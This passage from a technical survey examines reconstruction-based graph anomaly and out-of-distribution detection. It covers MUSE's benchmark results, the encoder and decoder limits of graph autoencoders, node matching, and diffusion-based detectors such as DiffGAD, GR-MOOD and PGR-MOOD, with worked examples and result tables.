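| GLADC | 68.2 | 63.4 | 64.2 |
| MUSE | 65.6 | 59.0 | 54.8 |
| Graph size only | 57.3 | 57.3 | 57.3 |

Without labels, MUSE scores only 1.7 points above a detector that uses only the number of nodes and edges, and with default settings it scores below that detector. Both gaps are far smaller than the uncertainty. Lu and Yan's 95% intervals are 53.2% to 66.9% for MUSE and 47.6% to 69.7% for graph size. SIGNET and OCGTL, which ranked below MUSE in Kim and colleagues' comparison, now score about 13 and 10 points above it.

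Seven of the nine datasets also appear in Kim and colleagues' tables. With class 0 as anomalous in both studies, MUSE averages 76.9% on these seven in the original and 60.0% in the later test. Different data splits account for some of the gap, and different node features for the proteins may also contribute.

Lu and Yan attribute most of the difference to labels. They reproduced four of the five published results they tried with MUSE's original code and splits, so the original numbers seem sound. On UB-GOLD's splits, only two of seven results came within five points of the published ones when they chose settings without labels. Four of seven did when they used labels to choose the second autoencoder's width, its learning rate and when to stop training it, which fits the suspicion that this autoencoder is fragile.

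The test somewhat disadvantages MUSE. Lu and Yan had to fix the second autoencoder's settings in advance, at 32 units and 500 epochs, and a different choice, also made without labels, might work better. They also treated class 0 as anomalous throughout, so the nine-dataset average doesn't measure how well MUSE still performs when the classes swap roles, which is its main advantage in the original results. They didn't test plain GAE. It is still unknown whether four numbers and a classifier beat a simple mean when no labelled anomalies are available.

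Lu and Yan also tested 12 other detectors on three datasets, swapping which class was treated as the anomaly, and the results again depended heavily on that choice. GLADC fell to about chance or below when the minority class was the anomaly, even with the checkpoint selected using test labels. OCGTL rose from 64.5% to 76.5%.

They also built anomalies with known changes in structure. In one test, the normal graphs contain two small shapes in equal proportions, a "house" and a "bowtie", each with five nodes and six edges. In the anomalies, houses make up 90% of the shapes in one version and 10% in another, while the distribution of graph sizes stays the same. This resembles the case MUSE should handle, because a graph made almost entirely of one familiar shape is more regular than the training graphs. MUSE scored 51.3% and 50.2%, while a detector that counts small subgraphs scored 90.1% and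 91.2%.

MUSE also stayed within two points of chance on a new shape and on three kinds of altered ring in real molecules. When the altered molecules were also larger than the normal ones, most other detectors improved sharply, but MUSE reached at most 55.6%. It may have learned too little about the graphs with these fixed settings for any summary of its errors to help.

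## Graph structures that the model cannot rebuild or tell apart

A richer summary of the errors, such as MUSE's four numbers, helps only if familiar and unfamiliar graphs produce different errors. Sometimes they can't, however good the training data. Graph size can dominate the score, the encoder can give different graphs the same vectors, and the decoder cannot output some graphs. Small worked examples prove that these faults exist, but how much they harm detectors on real data is less clear, because few experiments separate one cause from another.

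### Size and density

The density of a graph is the share of its node pairs that have an edge. A ring of 11 nodes has 11 edges among 55 pairs, a density of 0.2. A ring of 101 nodes has 101 edges among 5,050 pairs, a density of 0.02. Suppose a decoder outputs the same edge probability for all pairs, like the undersized autoencoder described earlier. Its mean cross-entropy is lowest when that probability equals the graph's density, and this minimum is 0.500 on the small ring and 0.098 on the large one.

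A decoder of this kind trained only on small rings outputs 0.2 for both. The table lists four ways to turn its errors into a score.

| Score | Ring of 11 | Ring of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Summed error | 27.5 | 1,267 |
| Mean error | 0.500 | 0.251 |
| Summed error per edge | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Edges and non-edges averaged separately | 0.916 | 0.916 |

The large ring's summed error is 46 times that of the training graphs, but its mean error is only half theirs. Most detectors use the mean, so they risk accepting large sparse graphs. In molecules and many other networks, the number of links per node stays about the same as the graph grows, so larger graphs are usually sparser. A real decoder does better than a constant prediction, but in a large sparse graph the mean is still taken mostly over easy non-edges.

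The last row of the table shows a simple fix, which averages the error over the edges and over the non-edges separately, then takes the mean of the two. A constant prediction $p$ then has an error of $-\tfrac12\ln p-\tfrac12\ln(1-p)$ at any density. The edge weight that Kim and colleagues use in training has a similar effect when its exponent is 1, but they leave it out of the score.

This fix discards information about density, which is a mistake if the OOD graphs are unusual because of their density. Another option is to use held-out ID graphs to learn to predict the error from the numbers of nodes and edges, then score each graph only by the difference between its actual and predicted error. This won't work for a graph much larger than any in the held-out set, but its size is itself a good reason to flag it.

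The ring-altered molecules that Lu and Yan built are a useful test. The main versions keep each molecule's atoms and its numbers of nodes and edges, so with a constant decoder none of the four scores in the table would change. MUSE was close to chance on these molecules, as we would expect if its score mostly follows density, though a badly trained model would give the same result.

### Graphs that the encoder confuses

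A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles each have six nodes and six edges, and every node has two neighbours. Suppose every node starts with the same feature, 1. After one round of adding each node's value to its neighbours' values, all 12 nodes have the value 3. After the next round they all have 9, and so on. Learned weights change these numbers but can't make them differ from node to node.

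The decoder therefore outputs the same probability p for every pair of nodes in both graphs. Each graph has six edges with an error of −ln p and nine non-edges with an error of −ln(1 − p). Since the two lists of errors are identical, their means, standard deviations and maximums are too, and a detector would give the triangles the same score as the hexagon, however many hexagons it was trained on.

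The Weisfeiler–Leman test, a classic method for checking whether two graphs could be the same, has this limit too. It first colours nodes by their features. In each round, a node's new colour depends on its old colour and on how many neighbours it has of each colour. If the colour counts of two graphs ever differ, the graphs are different; otherwise, the test is inconclusive.

A round of message passing uses no more information than a round of the Weisfeiler-Leman colour refinement test, so a standard GNN always gives nodes of the same colour the same vector. If the test can't tell two graphs apart, they have the same number of edges between any two colours, so any decoder that works on pairs of node vectors produces the same reconstruction errors for both. This limit applies to detection scores as well as encoders, whatever the model's weights or depth.

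When hydrogens are left out, the test can't tell some real molecules apart, such as decalin and bicyclopentyl. Decalin has two rings of six carbons that share a side, while bicyclopentyl has two rings of five carbons joined by a bond. Both have ten carbons and 11 carbon-carbon bonds. More varied atoms usually help, because they give the nodes different starting colours. The risk is greater in social networks without node features. Using each node's degree as its feature doesn't help with the hexagon and triangles, where every degree is 2.

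One fix is to add node features that describe the structure around each node, such as the number of triangles it belongs to. This count is 0 for nodes in the hexagon and 1 for nodes in the triangles, so the encoder can distinguish the graphs. A feature decoder trained only on hexagons will probably rebuild the 1 as something close to 0, and this error helps detect the triangles as out-of-distribution. But all nodes in the same graph still share one vector, so the structure decoder can't distinguish pairs with edges from pairs without them.

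Position features solve that problem by giving the nodes of one graph different values. A common choice is the eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian matrix, which is the diagonal matrix of degrees minus A. For the hexagon, two of these eigenvectors space the nodes evenly around a circle. If the circle has radius 2, the inner product is 2 for neighbours, −2 for nodes two steps apart and −4 for opposite nodes. The sigmoid turns these into edge probabilities of 0.88, 0.12 and 0.02, and the mean error falls to 0.105, compared with at least 0.693 when the nodes have identical vectors.

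The same eigenvectors can also make the two triangles easy to rebuild by placing them at opposite ends of a line. Both graphs may then have small errors, which would leave the detector no better at telling them apart. The more completely the position features describe A, the closer the model comes to copying it. Eigenvectors also have arbitrary signs, so the same graph can get different scores unless the model accounts for this.

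Random noise is a cruder way to make nodes differ. *The quest for the GRAph Level autoEncoder (GRALE)* (Krzakala, Melo and colleagues, 2025) adds it to the node features of an autoencoder that compresses an entire molecule into one code. GRALE perfectly rebuilt 93.0% of new molecules with up to 16 non-hydrogen atoms. This fell to 64.4% without the noise, and to 53.2% when a GNN replaced the attention-based encoder, which also receives the distance between every pair of atoms. In a detector, though, noise makes the scores random, as it does in a VGAE.

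These results are about rebuilding familiar molecules. The direct evidence on detection suggests other causes of failure. In Lu and Yan's test with houses and bowties, for example, MUSE was near chance, even though a GNN can tell these shapes apart because only the bowtie has a node with four neighbours.

Cai and colleagues also tested eight node-level detectors on graphs where the Weisfeiler–Leman limit doesn't apply, because every node has its own random features. They rewired the edges of OOD nodes to make linked nodes more likely to share a hidden trait, without changing any node's degree or features. Average AUROC stayed between 48.9% and 51.5%, as it did when they changed the features instead. None of these detectors uses reconstruction error to score nodes. A graph autoencoder might even give these OOD nodes lower errors than in-distribution nodes, because neighbours that are more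 alike make a node's features easier to rebuild.

### Graphs that an inner product cannot represent

The decoder also limits which graphs the model can rebuild. In a star graph, for example, ten leaves each have an edge to a central hub but no edges to each other. If all nodes have the same features, the leaves share one vector. The usual decoder then scores each pair of leaves as it would score a leaf paired with itself, which is a diagonal entry of A, and gives the pair an edge probability of at least 0.5.

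Each of the 45 pairs of leaves therefore has an error of at least 0.693, although no two leaves are connected. The decoder can rebuild the ten real edges almost perfectly if the leaves have very short vectors and the hub has a very long one, but the mean error over all 55 pairs is still at least 0.567. Predicting the graph's edge density for every pair would give a lower mean error of 0.474.

This can give an unfamiliar graph a much lower reconstruction error than the training graphs. Suppose a one-layer GIN has trained on these stars and gives each leaf the code 0.1 and the hub the code 30. Its mean error on a star is 0.58. In a graph of 11 nodes that all have edges to each other, each node has ten neighbours, just like the hub, so each gets the code 30. The decoder correctly predicts an edge between every pair, and the error is almost zero. This isn't the reconstruction flip that Kim and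 colleagues describe, because the new graph doesn't contain a stronger version of a pattern in the stars. With more layers, the result would depend on the weights.

The extra network that Kim and colleagues put before the inner product doesn't help, because it gives identical vectors identical outputs. A learned bias does make the star easy to rebuild. With $\mathrm{sigmoid}(z_i z_j^{\top}-4)$, leaf codes of 0.1 and a hub code of 80, every pair of nodes in the star has an error of about 0.02. But the fully connected graph would still have a lower error, so the bias doesn't correct the ranking.

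Short codes limit which graphs the decoder can rebuild, even if every node has its own vector. Without a bias, the decoder gives an unlinked pair a probability below 0.5 only if the inner product of the two vectors is negative. In k dimensions, at most k + 1 vectors can all have negative inner products with one another. With the 16-number codes of Kipf and Welling, the limit is 17 nodes. By Turán's theorem, among 1,000 nodes with no edges between them, the decoder must then give at least 5.8% of the pairs a probability of 0.5 or more. In a sparse network, these false edges can greatly outnumber the real ones.

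Seshadhri, Stolman and colleagues (2020), in *The impossibility of low rank representations for triangle-rich complex networks*, proved a related result for networks in which nodes have few links but their neighbors are often linked to each other. In their model, each node has one vector, and the probability of an edge between two nodes is the inner product of their vectors, cut off at 0 and 1. They assume that a network of n nodes has, on average, at least Δn triangles among nodes with an expected degree of at most c. If c and Δ stay fixed as the network grows, the dimension of the vectors must grow almost in proportion to n.

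The argument is simplest when all vectors have the same length. For triangles to form, their edges must be likely, so the vectors can't be too short. Low degrees require most pairs to have inner products near zero or below, so the vectors must point in many different directions, and a space with few dimensions doesn't have enough of them.

The theorem is less restrictive in practice than it sounds. In the equal-length case, the minimum number of dimensions is

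$$\frac{n\,\Delta^2}{c\,(\Delta^2+c^4)}.$$

With c = 10 and Δ = 1, the theorem requires only about ten dimensions for a network of a million nodes. The general bound is weaker still. The experiments are more worrying. Seshadhri and colleagues fitted 100-dimensional vectors to a coauthorship network of physicists, then generated new networks from them. The new networks had 100 to 1,000 times fewer triangles among low-degree nodes than the original. Other functions of the inner product, which the theorem doesn't cover, did no better.

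Chanpuriya, Tsourakakis and colleagues (2020), in *Node Embeddings and Exact Low-Rank Representations of Complex Networks*, replied that the problem comes from using one vector per node. They give each node two vectors, $x_i$ and $y_i$, and compute the edge from $x_i y_j^{\top}$, which can be negative even when i and j have the same vectors. Three dimensions are then enough for any number of separate triangles. If each triangle's nodes sit close together on a line, with more than two units between triangles, then 2 minus the squared distance is above 1 within a triangle and below 0 between triangles. Two three-dimensional vectors per node can produce this expression exactly. The learned bias is a special case of this model, with −4 as an extra entry in every $x_i$ and 1 as the matching entry in every $y_j$.

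They also proved that 2c + 1 dimensions can represent any graph whose nodes have at most c neighbours. They rebuilt 11 real networks perfectly with 16 to 128 dimensions. The physics network needed 32, and Cora needed 16.

Together, the two papers suggest that a detector with one vector per node may be unable to rebuild familiar networks, while a detector with two may be able to rebuild any network, including unfamiliar ones. If no atom in a molecule has more than four neighbours, nine dimensions can represent its bonds exactly, whether or not the molecule makes chemical sense. Chanpuriya and colleagues warn that a very low error may only reflect a low maximum degree.

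Chanpuriya and colleagues also measured how many dimensions it took to rebuild random networks with about the same degrees as the real ones. The real Facebook network took 32 and the random ones 96, so a 32-dimensional code could separate familiar structure from random links. For Cora, both took 16, and no network was rebuilt perfectly with fewer. But they fitted new vectors to each network, whereas an autoencoder has to produce them with an encoder trained on other graphs. Neither paper tested detection, so it isn't known how much of this applies there.

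### Matching rebuilt nodes to the originals

GAE encodes each node as one vector, so the rebuilt matrix keeps the original node order, and the program can compare it with A entry by entry. But the encoding grows with the graph. At 16 numbers per node, a protein with 284 nodes needs 4,544 numbers.

An autoencoder that compresses the whole graph into a fixed-size code puts a stricter limit on what the code can store. GRALE, for example, uses 512 numbers for a molecule with up to 32 atoms. The code shouldn't depend on the order in which a file lists the atoms, so the decoder doesn't receive that order and has to generate its own.

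In the ethanol example, the file lists the atoms as C–C–O. Suppose the decoder rebuilds the molecule perfectly but lists it as O–C–C. This leaves A unchanged but swaps the first and third rows of X, so the squared error is 4. The error would also be 4 if the decoder had output dimethyl ether, C–O–C, so a direct comparison can't distinguish a perfect reconstruction from the wrong molecule.

The solution is to try all orders and keep the smallest error:

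$$\min_P\ \lVert A-P\hat AP^{\top}\rVert^2+\lVert X-P\hat X\rVert^2 ,$$

where each matrix P puts the rebuilt nodes in a different order. The error for ethanol is now 0, and for dimethyl ether it is still 4. Three atoms have only six possible orders, but 32 atoms have about 2.6 × 10³⁵. The problem is NP-complete in general, so there is no known method that solves every large case quickly.

A common shortcut allows soft matches, in which a node can correspond partly to several others. The loss can then again be zero for different graphs that the encoder cannot tell apart. If each node of the hexagon is matched one-sixth to each node of the two triangles, the matching matrix T has 1/6 in every entry. With A and B as the adjacency matrices of the hexagon and the triangles, AT and TB both have 1/3 in every entry, so a loss that compares them is zero. Méndez, Krzakala and colleagues (2026) proved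 in *Graph Matching Relaxations and Amortization for Supervised Graph Prediction* that another soft version, the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, is zero only if the graphs are the same apart from the order of their nodes.

They trained models to predict a molecule from a list of its substructures, using a second network to predict the matching. The models got 15.8% of the molecules exactly right with the Gromov–Wasserstein loss, but never more than 0.5% with any of four alternatives.

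GRALE also learns to predict the matching, and it works much better than older models. On molecules with up to 16 atoms, it rebuilt 93.0% perfectly, compared with 41.0% for PIGVAE, which introduced learned matching, and 7.8% for GraphVAE, which searches for a matching. On molecules with up to 32 atoms, GRALE's figure fell to 66.8%, so it made at least one mistake on about a third of these ordinary molecules.

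Krzakala and colleagues examined the two molecules with the largest errors out of 1,000 and found that both were highly symmetrical. One had six atoms that the Weisfeiler–Leman test can't tell apart. The matcher confuses similar atoms because they get similar vectors. A wrong one-to-one match can only raise the error above its true minimum, so a detector based on this error would tend to give false alarms on symmetrical molecules.

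Poor matching also affects what the model learns. Cunow and Großmann (2025), in *Auto-encoding Molecules*, trained autoencoders on molecules small enough that the best order could be found. Without any matching, training settled almost at once on a poor solution. Of the new molecules they then generated, 25% were valid, unique and absent from the training data with the best order, 18% when the program picked from the ten best orders, and 7% when it picked from the 100 best.

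Krzakala and colleagues trained GRALE on graphs in which neighbouring nodes never have the same colour, then gave it graphs with some colours changed at random. Its reconstructions obeyed the rule much more often than the inputs did. This is encouraging for detection, because when an autoencoder corrects a violation, its output must differ from its input there, and reconstruction scores measure that difference. However, they didn't use the reconstruction errors to detect the altered graphs, so the test doesn't show how often ordinary mistakes would hide the corrections.

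### A small unfamiliar part in a large graph

In the alcohol with 20 carbons, the oxygen barely showed in the mean error. The problem gets worse as graphs grow. Suppose the errors on ordinary node pairs are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, and an OOD graph differs only in having an extra error of 3 on ten of its pairs. The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, for three ways of summarising the errors under these assumptions.

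| Nodes | Node pairs | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean of ten largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 19,900 | 62 | 90 | 100 |
| 2,000 | 1,999,000 | 51 | 55 | 100 |

The unfamiliar part adds 30 to the summed error at every graph size, but the random variation in the sum grows in proportion to the number of nodes. The mean is nearly useless by 200 nodes. The standard deviation, which MUSE also uses, works better but fails by 2,000 nodes.

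Assuming normal errors makes the ten largest errors seem a better score than they are, because some ordinary edges in a real graph are impossible to predict. If the decoder gives 1% of familiar edges a probability of only 0.01, each of those edges has an error of 4.6. A graph with 400 edges has about four of them, and one with 4,000 edges has about 40, which fill the top ten and hide the unfamiliar pairs. The score also rises with graph size, so it needs the same size correction as the mean.

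Message passing may reduce the problem. A change in one place alters the vectors of all nodes within a few steps, and each of those nodes belongs to many pairs. If the errors for those pairs also rise, the effect of the unfamiliar part is no longer limited to ten pairs. But the errors may also fall, as they did for the 11 fully connected nodes.

Few studies have measured this effect in real detectors. Cai and colleagues warn that combining node vectors into one vector for the graph can hide local novelty, but they don't test this. Lu and Yan's altered molecules come closest to a test, because moving or replacing a ring changes only part of a molecule. However, the encoder or the training could also explain their results, so they can't isolate dilution. A clearer experiment would insert the same unfamiliar part into ID graphs of increasing size and compare the errors on that part with the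 score of the whole graph. If the local errors stayed high while the AUROC fell, averaging would be the cause.

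## Rebuilding graphs with diffusion and other generative models

A diffusion model changes the entries of the adjacency matrix A directly, so it avoids the limits of computing every edge from one short vector per node. It also rebuilds the graph from a corrupted copy of the input instead of a compressed code. As long as enough of the copy survives, the rebuilt nodes stay in their original order and don't have to be matched to the input nodes. But the user has to choose how much to corrupt the copy, and that choice largely determines what the reconstruction error measures.

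### Adding and removing noise

The simplest version adds independent Gaussian noise to every entry of both matrices:

$$A_t=A+\sigma_t E_A,\qquad X_t=X+\sigma_t E_X .$$

$E_A$ and $E_X$ hold random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $\sigma_t$ grows with the step t. With $\sigma_t = 0.2$, the entry for ethanol's carbon–carbon bond might change from 1 to 1.1, and the entry for its two end atoms, which share no bond, from 0 to −0.1, so the bond is still obvious. With $\sigma_t = 5$, the same two entries might be −3 and 6, and the noise hides almost all of the molecule's structure.

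A network learns to estimate the noise from the noisy graph and the step number. To rebuild a graph, the program removes a little of the estimated noise, runs the network on the result, and repeats this until none is left. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing OOD Detection in Molecular Graphs*, write the two directions as

$$dG_t=f_t(G_t)\,dt+g(t)\,dw,\qquad dG_t=\big[f_t(G_t)-g(t)^2S_\theta(G_t,t)\big]dt+g(t)\,d\bar w .$$

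Here $G_t$ stands for both noisy matrices, $f_t$ is a fixed linear change, g(t) sets how fast noise enters, and w and $\bar w$ are the sources of randomness. $S_\theta$, the learned part, consists of two GNNs, one for A and one for X. It estimates the direction in which a small change to the noisy graph would raise its probability fastest.

Adding Gaussian noise to the adjacency matrix A turns its entries into decimals, so it no longer describes a graph. A discrete model flips entries instead, so every intermediate step is still a graph. If each step flips an entry with 5% probability, the entry has a 33% chance of differing from its original value after ten steps and an almost 50% chance after 50. *Balanced Anomaly-guided Ego-graph Diffusion Model for Inductive Graph Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses discrete noise on A, but to generate new graphs rather than to score existing ones.

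### Choosing the noise level

An idealised denoiser makes the effect of the noise level easy to calculate. Suppose it treats each pair of nodes separately and knows that a share p of the training graphs have an edge there. If the noisy entry is a, the log-odds that the original graph had the edge are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac{a-\tfrac12}{\sigma^2}.$$

The first term comes from training and the second from the input. The table gives the resulting probability for a real edge whose noisy entry stays at 1.

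| Noise σ | Edge in 99% of training graphs | Edge in 50% | Edge in 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 88% | 7% |
| 1 | 99.4% | 62% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 51% | 1.0% |

With σ = 0.2, the denoiser returns the input, including the edge that almost never occurs in training, so the error does not indicate novelty. With σ = 0.5, it erases the rare edge and mostly keeps the others, as detection requires. With σ = 5, it returns a typical ID graph regardless of the input, so the error is large even for ordinary graphs wherever their edges vary.

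*Unsupervised 3D out-of-distribution detection with latent diffusion models* (2023) describes this as the same trade-off as choosing the size of an autoencoder's code. Diffusion has the advantage that the user can change the noise level without retraining. Graham, Pinaya and colleagues (2022) use this in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, where they rebuild each image from a range of noise levels and combine the errors. Of the graph detectors described below, those that rebuild their input use a single noise level for each score.

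No noise level removes the reconstruction flip. In the earlier community graphs, the link probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3 in training and 0.9 and 0.1 in the unseen graphs. After heavy noise, an ideal diffusion model generates a new graph like those in training. On average, that graph differs from another training graph on 42% of node pairs but from an unseen graph on only 34%, so the unseen graphs get the lower error. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) also warn in *DUO* that diffusion models may rebuild OOD inputs as well as ID inputs or better. Their remedy combines the reconstruction error with a measure of how sensitive the model's internal features are, but it isn't designed specifically for graphs.

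### Diffusion on node vectors

Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) apply diffusion to single nodes in *DiffGAD*. They first train an autoencoder like DOMINANT, then add noise to its node vectors and train a diffusion model to remove the noise. The autoencoder's decoder turns the cleaned vectors back into A and X, and the usual weighted error is the node's score. The method inherits the decoder's limits but takes little compute. Denoising took 50 steps and 0.17 seconds in their timing test.

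The diffusion step barely helps on its own. Li, Gao and colleagues compared the autoencoder, the autoencoder with plain diffusion, and their full method on five of the datasets with natural outliers. The table gives the AUROC for each.

| Method | Weibo | Reddit | Disney | Books | Enron | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 92.0 | 56.1 | 40.3 | 59.1 | 59.1 | 61.3 |
| With plain diffusion | 91.6 | 55.8 | 49.1 | 58.3 | 57.7 | 62.5 |
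| DiffGAD | 93.4 | 56.3 | 54.5 | 66.4 | 71.6 | 68.4 |

Plain diffusion lowers the AUROC slightly on four datasets. The mean rises only because of Disney, which has six outliers.

The full method adds a second diffusion model, which also receives a vector c describing the typical node. This vector is a weighted average of the rebuilt node vectors, with less weight on those that differ from the current average. The two noise estimates are then combined as

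$$\tilde\epsilon=(1+\lambda)\,\epsilon(z_t,t)-\lambda\,\epsilon(z_t,c,t).$$

With λ = 0, this is plain diffusion. A larger λ amplifies the part of the first model's output for a node that the typical node doesn't account for. On Books, Disney and Enron, the best results came with λ = 2, the largest value tested.

The best noise level also depended on the dataset. With 500 noise steps available, detection worked best with little noise on Weibo and with much more on Books and Disney. Starting from pure noise was worse than the best intermediate level on all three. This fits the calculation above, but choosing the level is hard in practice because comparing AUROC at different noise levels requires labelled outliers. The noising formula is also worth checking before reimplementing the method, because one version in the paper leaves almost pure noise at step 1, although the text treats step 1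 as the mildest.

DiffGAD's lead over other detectors is less certain than its mean score suggests. On most datasets, Li, Gao and colleagues compare it with BOND's averages over random settings. Their own autoencoder reaches 92.0% on Weibo, while BOND reports 85.0% for DOMINANT, so part of the lead probably comes from better settings. On Enron, they reran the other detectors and got much lower results than BOND had published. DOMINANT, for example, scored 53.7% instead of 73.1%. DiffGAD's 71.6% is above the rerun result but below the published one. On DGraph, three other reconstruction detectors ranked borrowers worse than chance, while DiffGAD scored 52.4%, slightly better than chance.

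### GR-MOOD

Shen and colleagues built GR-MOOD to test whether diffusion could detect unfamiliar drug molecules. It starts from GDSS, an existing diffusion model for graphs, trained on 113,000 small organic molecules from the QM9 collection and then fine-tuned on the ID molecules. For each new molecule, GR-MOOD adds noise to A and X and denoises them to get a rebuilt molecule. A separate GNN, trained on ID data, turns the original and the rebuilt molecule into one vector each, z and $\hat z$. The score is their cosine similarity,

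$$\mathrm{sim}(G,\hat G)=\frac{z\cdot\hat z}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert\hat z\rVert},$$

and a low value counts as evidence that the molecule is OOD.

When Shen and colleagues plotted these similarities, the ID and OOD molecules overlapped heavily. They point out that drug molecules share many parts, such as benzene rings, so the GNN gives most of them similar vectors. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of the vectors. If the GNN adds up its node vectors, a ring of six carbons and a ring of 12 have a cosine similarity of 1, because every atom in both rings has the same vector. Any two molecules that the GNN maps to the same vector, such as decalin and bicyclopentyl, also score 1.

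Shen and colleagues report that GR-MOOD's output follows the input's distribution instead of the one learned in training. Too little noise may be part of the reason, since a denoiser does this when the noise leaves most of the input intact. Their experiments used one to ten noising steps, and performance improved with more iterations.

More iterations take more time, however. Diffusion models can need hundreds or thousands of denoising steps, and GR-MOOD repeats them for every molecule it tests. Screening a million molecules with 1,000 steps each means running both denoising networks a billion times, whereas an autoencoder runs only once per molecule.

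### PGR-MOOD

Their second detector, PGR-MOOD, replaces both the cosine similarity and the rebuilding of each molecule. It compares graphs by their Fused Gromov–Wasserstein (FGW) distance, which looks for the best soft match between their nodes:

$$\mathrm{FGW}(G_1,G_2)=\min_{\pi}\sum_{i,j,k,l}\Big[\alpha\big(A_1(i,j)-A_2(k,l)\big)^2+(1-\alpha)\lVert X_1(i)-X_2(k)\rVert^2\Big]\pi_{ik}\pi_{jl}.$$

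$\pi_{ik}$ is the amount of weight that the match assigns from node i in the first graph to node k in the second. All nodes in a graph have equal weight, the weights add up to 1, and the match must use all of them. Here α is the weight on structure, whereas in the earlier scores it was the weight on features. Shen and colleagues set α to 0.5.

For example, matching the atoms of ethanol (C–C–O) and dimethyl ether (C–O–C) by position in the chain gives identical bonds but two wrong elements, for a mismatch of 0.5 × 4/3 = 0.67. Matching oxygen to oxygen gets the elements right but leaves one bond in each molecule without a counterpart, for a mismatch of 0.5 × 4/9 = 0.22. No soft match gives a lower value, so the distance is 0.22.

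FGW can compare graphs of different sizes, but the distance between them can be zero. For example, if all atoms are carbon, the distance between a bonded pair and a ring of four is zero. Opposite atoms in the ring have the same two neighbours, so FGW can match each opposite pair to one atom of the smaller molecule without any mismatch.

Instead of rebuilding every molecule, PGR-MOOD prepares a few prototype graphs in advance. The guiding loss for a prototype $\bar G$ is

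$$L_{guide}=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{FGW}(G_{in},\bar G)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{FGW}(G_{out},\bar G)\big],$$

where $G_{in}$ is an ID training graph and $G_{out}$ a synthetic outlier. To make the outliers, Shen and colleagues disturb the weights of the trained diffusion model and generate graphs with the damaged version. They then take a batch of 128 training molecules, add noise to one of them, and denoise it. At each denoising step they also move the graph slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, so the result ends up close to the batch and away from the outliers. Each batch produces one prototype.

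A new molecule's score is its similarity to the closest prototype, which is the inverse of the FGW distance between them. If its distances to three prototypes are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, the score is 1/0.2 = 5.

PGR-MOOD is closer to a nearest-neighbour detector with generated reference points than to a reconstruction method. Shen and colleagues say that a prototype can be viewed as the reconstruction of both ID and OOD graphs, but this is a loose use of the term, since the prototype does not change with the input molecule. PGR-MOOD therefore has the weaknesses of nearest-neighbour detectors. It can reject a rare kind of ID molecule because no prototype resembles it, and it can accept OOD molecules that lie near the centre of the training data, as COX2 molecules did in Lu and Yan's test on BZR.

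It is also unclear how much the diffusion model contributes to the prototypes, since each one starts from a real training molecule with at most ten steps of noise added. An obvious test would be to use unaltered training molecules as prototypes, such as the one in each batch with the lowest average distance to the rest, but Shen and colleagues don't report this. They found that varying the number of prototypes from two to 16 made little difference.

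### Results on drug molecules

Shen and colleagues tested both detectors on DrugOOD and GOOD, two benchmarks that split molecules into in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) sets. The splits are based on core structure (scaffold), size, or the laboratory test that supplied the data (assay). IC50 and EC50 measure a drug's potency.

The strongest rival overall was GOOD-D (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2023), which compares two encodings of a graph instead of rebuilding it. One GNN encodes the graph with its ordinary node features, and another encodes the same graph with features that describe structure, such as a node's degree and the chance that a random walk returns to it. Training on ID graphs makes the two encodings agree, and disagreement on a new graph raises its OOD score. AAGOD, the other rival in the table, learns to amplify structural patterns that help separate ID from OOD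 graphs. The values in the table are AUROC.

| Dataset and split | GR-MOOD | GOOD-D | AAGOD | PGR-MOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC50, scaffold | 78.8 | 85.4 | 84.2 | 91.6 |
| IC50, size | 68.5 | 91.6 | 84.8 | 93.8 |
| IC50, assay | 61.9 | 81.4 | 71.9 | 83.7 |
| EC50, scaffold | 71.2 | 82.5 | 77.2 | 87.5 |
| EC50, size | 73.8 | 92.5 | 78.7 | 97.7 |
| EC50, assay | 60.2 | 65.2 | 74.6 | 86.7 |
| HIV, scaffold | 61.2 | 62.4 | 74.8 | 85.6 |
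| HIV, size | 69.7 | 72.2 | 63.4 | 88.4 |
| PCBA, scaffold | 70.1 | 85.7 | 79.1 | 86.6 |
| PCBA, size | 71.5 | 78.3 | 64.9 | 83.8 |

GR-MOOD is the only one of these detectors that scores a molecule by rebuilding it. It trails GOOD-D on all ten tests, by 11 points on average, but Shen and colleagues call its performance comparable to GOOD-D's or better, based on two tests, IC50 scaffold and EC50 assay. These are among the four tests where GR-MOOD has a lower FPR95 than GOOD-D. On the IC50 size split, GR-MOOD's FPR95 is 70.8%, compared with 17.0% for GOOD-D.

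PGR-MOOD has the highest AUROC on every test. Its reported average gain of 8.54% over the best rival is a relative improvement, equal to about 6.7 AUROC points. The lead is clear on HIV and EC50 assay but less than one point on PCBA scaffold. On the HIV size split, GR-MOOD has a lower FPR95 than PGR-MOOD (60.6% against 65.2%).

Some of the comparisons are unfair to the weaker rivals. On IC50 scaffold, the results for four of them, including OCGIN and GLocalKD, match those in an earlier paper on a detector called GraphDE to the second decimal, including the standard deviations. In that paper, 30% of the training data were outliers. GOOD-D and AAGOD don't appear there, so this problem doesn't affect the main comparison. The size splits define OOD by size, so counting atoms is the obvious baseline, but Shen and colleagues didn't include it.

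They also tested PGR-MOOD with parts removed and concluded that the FGW distance matters more than the synthetic outliers on every dataset and measure. Their figures don't support this. The table shows how many points each score fell after each removal, with AUROC first and the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR) second.

| Removed | EC50 | IC50 | HIV | PCBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to ID graphs | 4.6 / 7.7 | 5.1 / 4.3 | 3.3 / 5.8 | 5.9 / 6.4 |
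| Distance from synthetic outliers | 2.4 / 2.3 | 1.8 / 2.0 | 2.6 / 2.4 | 1.1 / 3.7 |
| FGW, replaced by cosine similarity | 0.8 / 4.8 | 1.2 / 3.6 | 0.5 / 3.2 | 2.1 / 4.8 |

Replacing FGW costs more than dropping the outliers in AUPR on all four datasets, but in AUROC only on PCBA.

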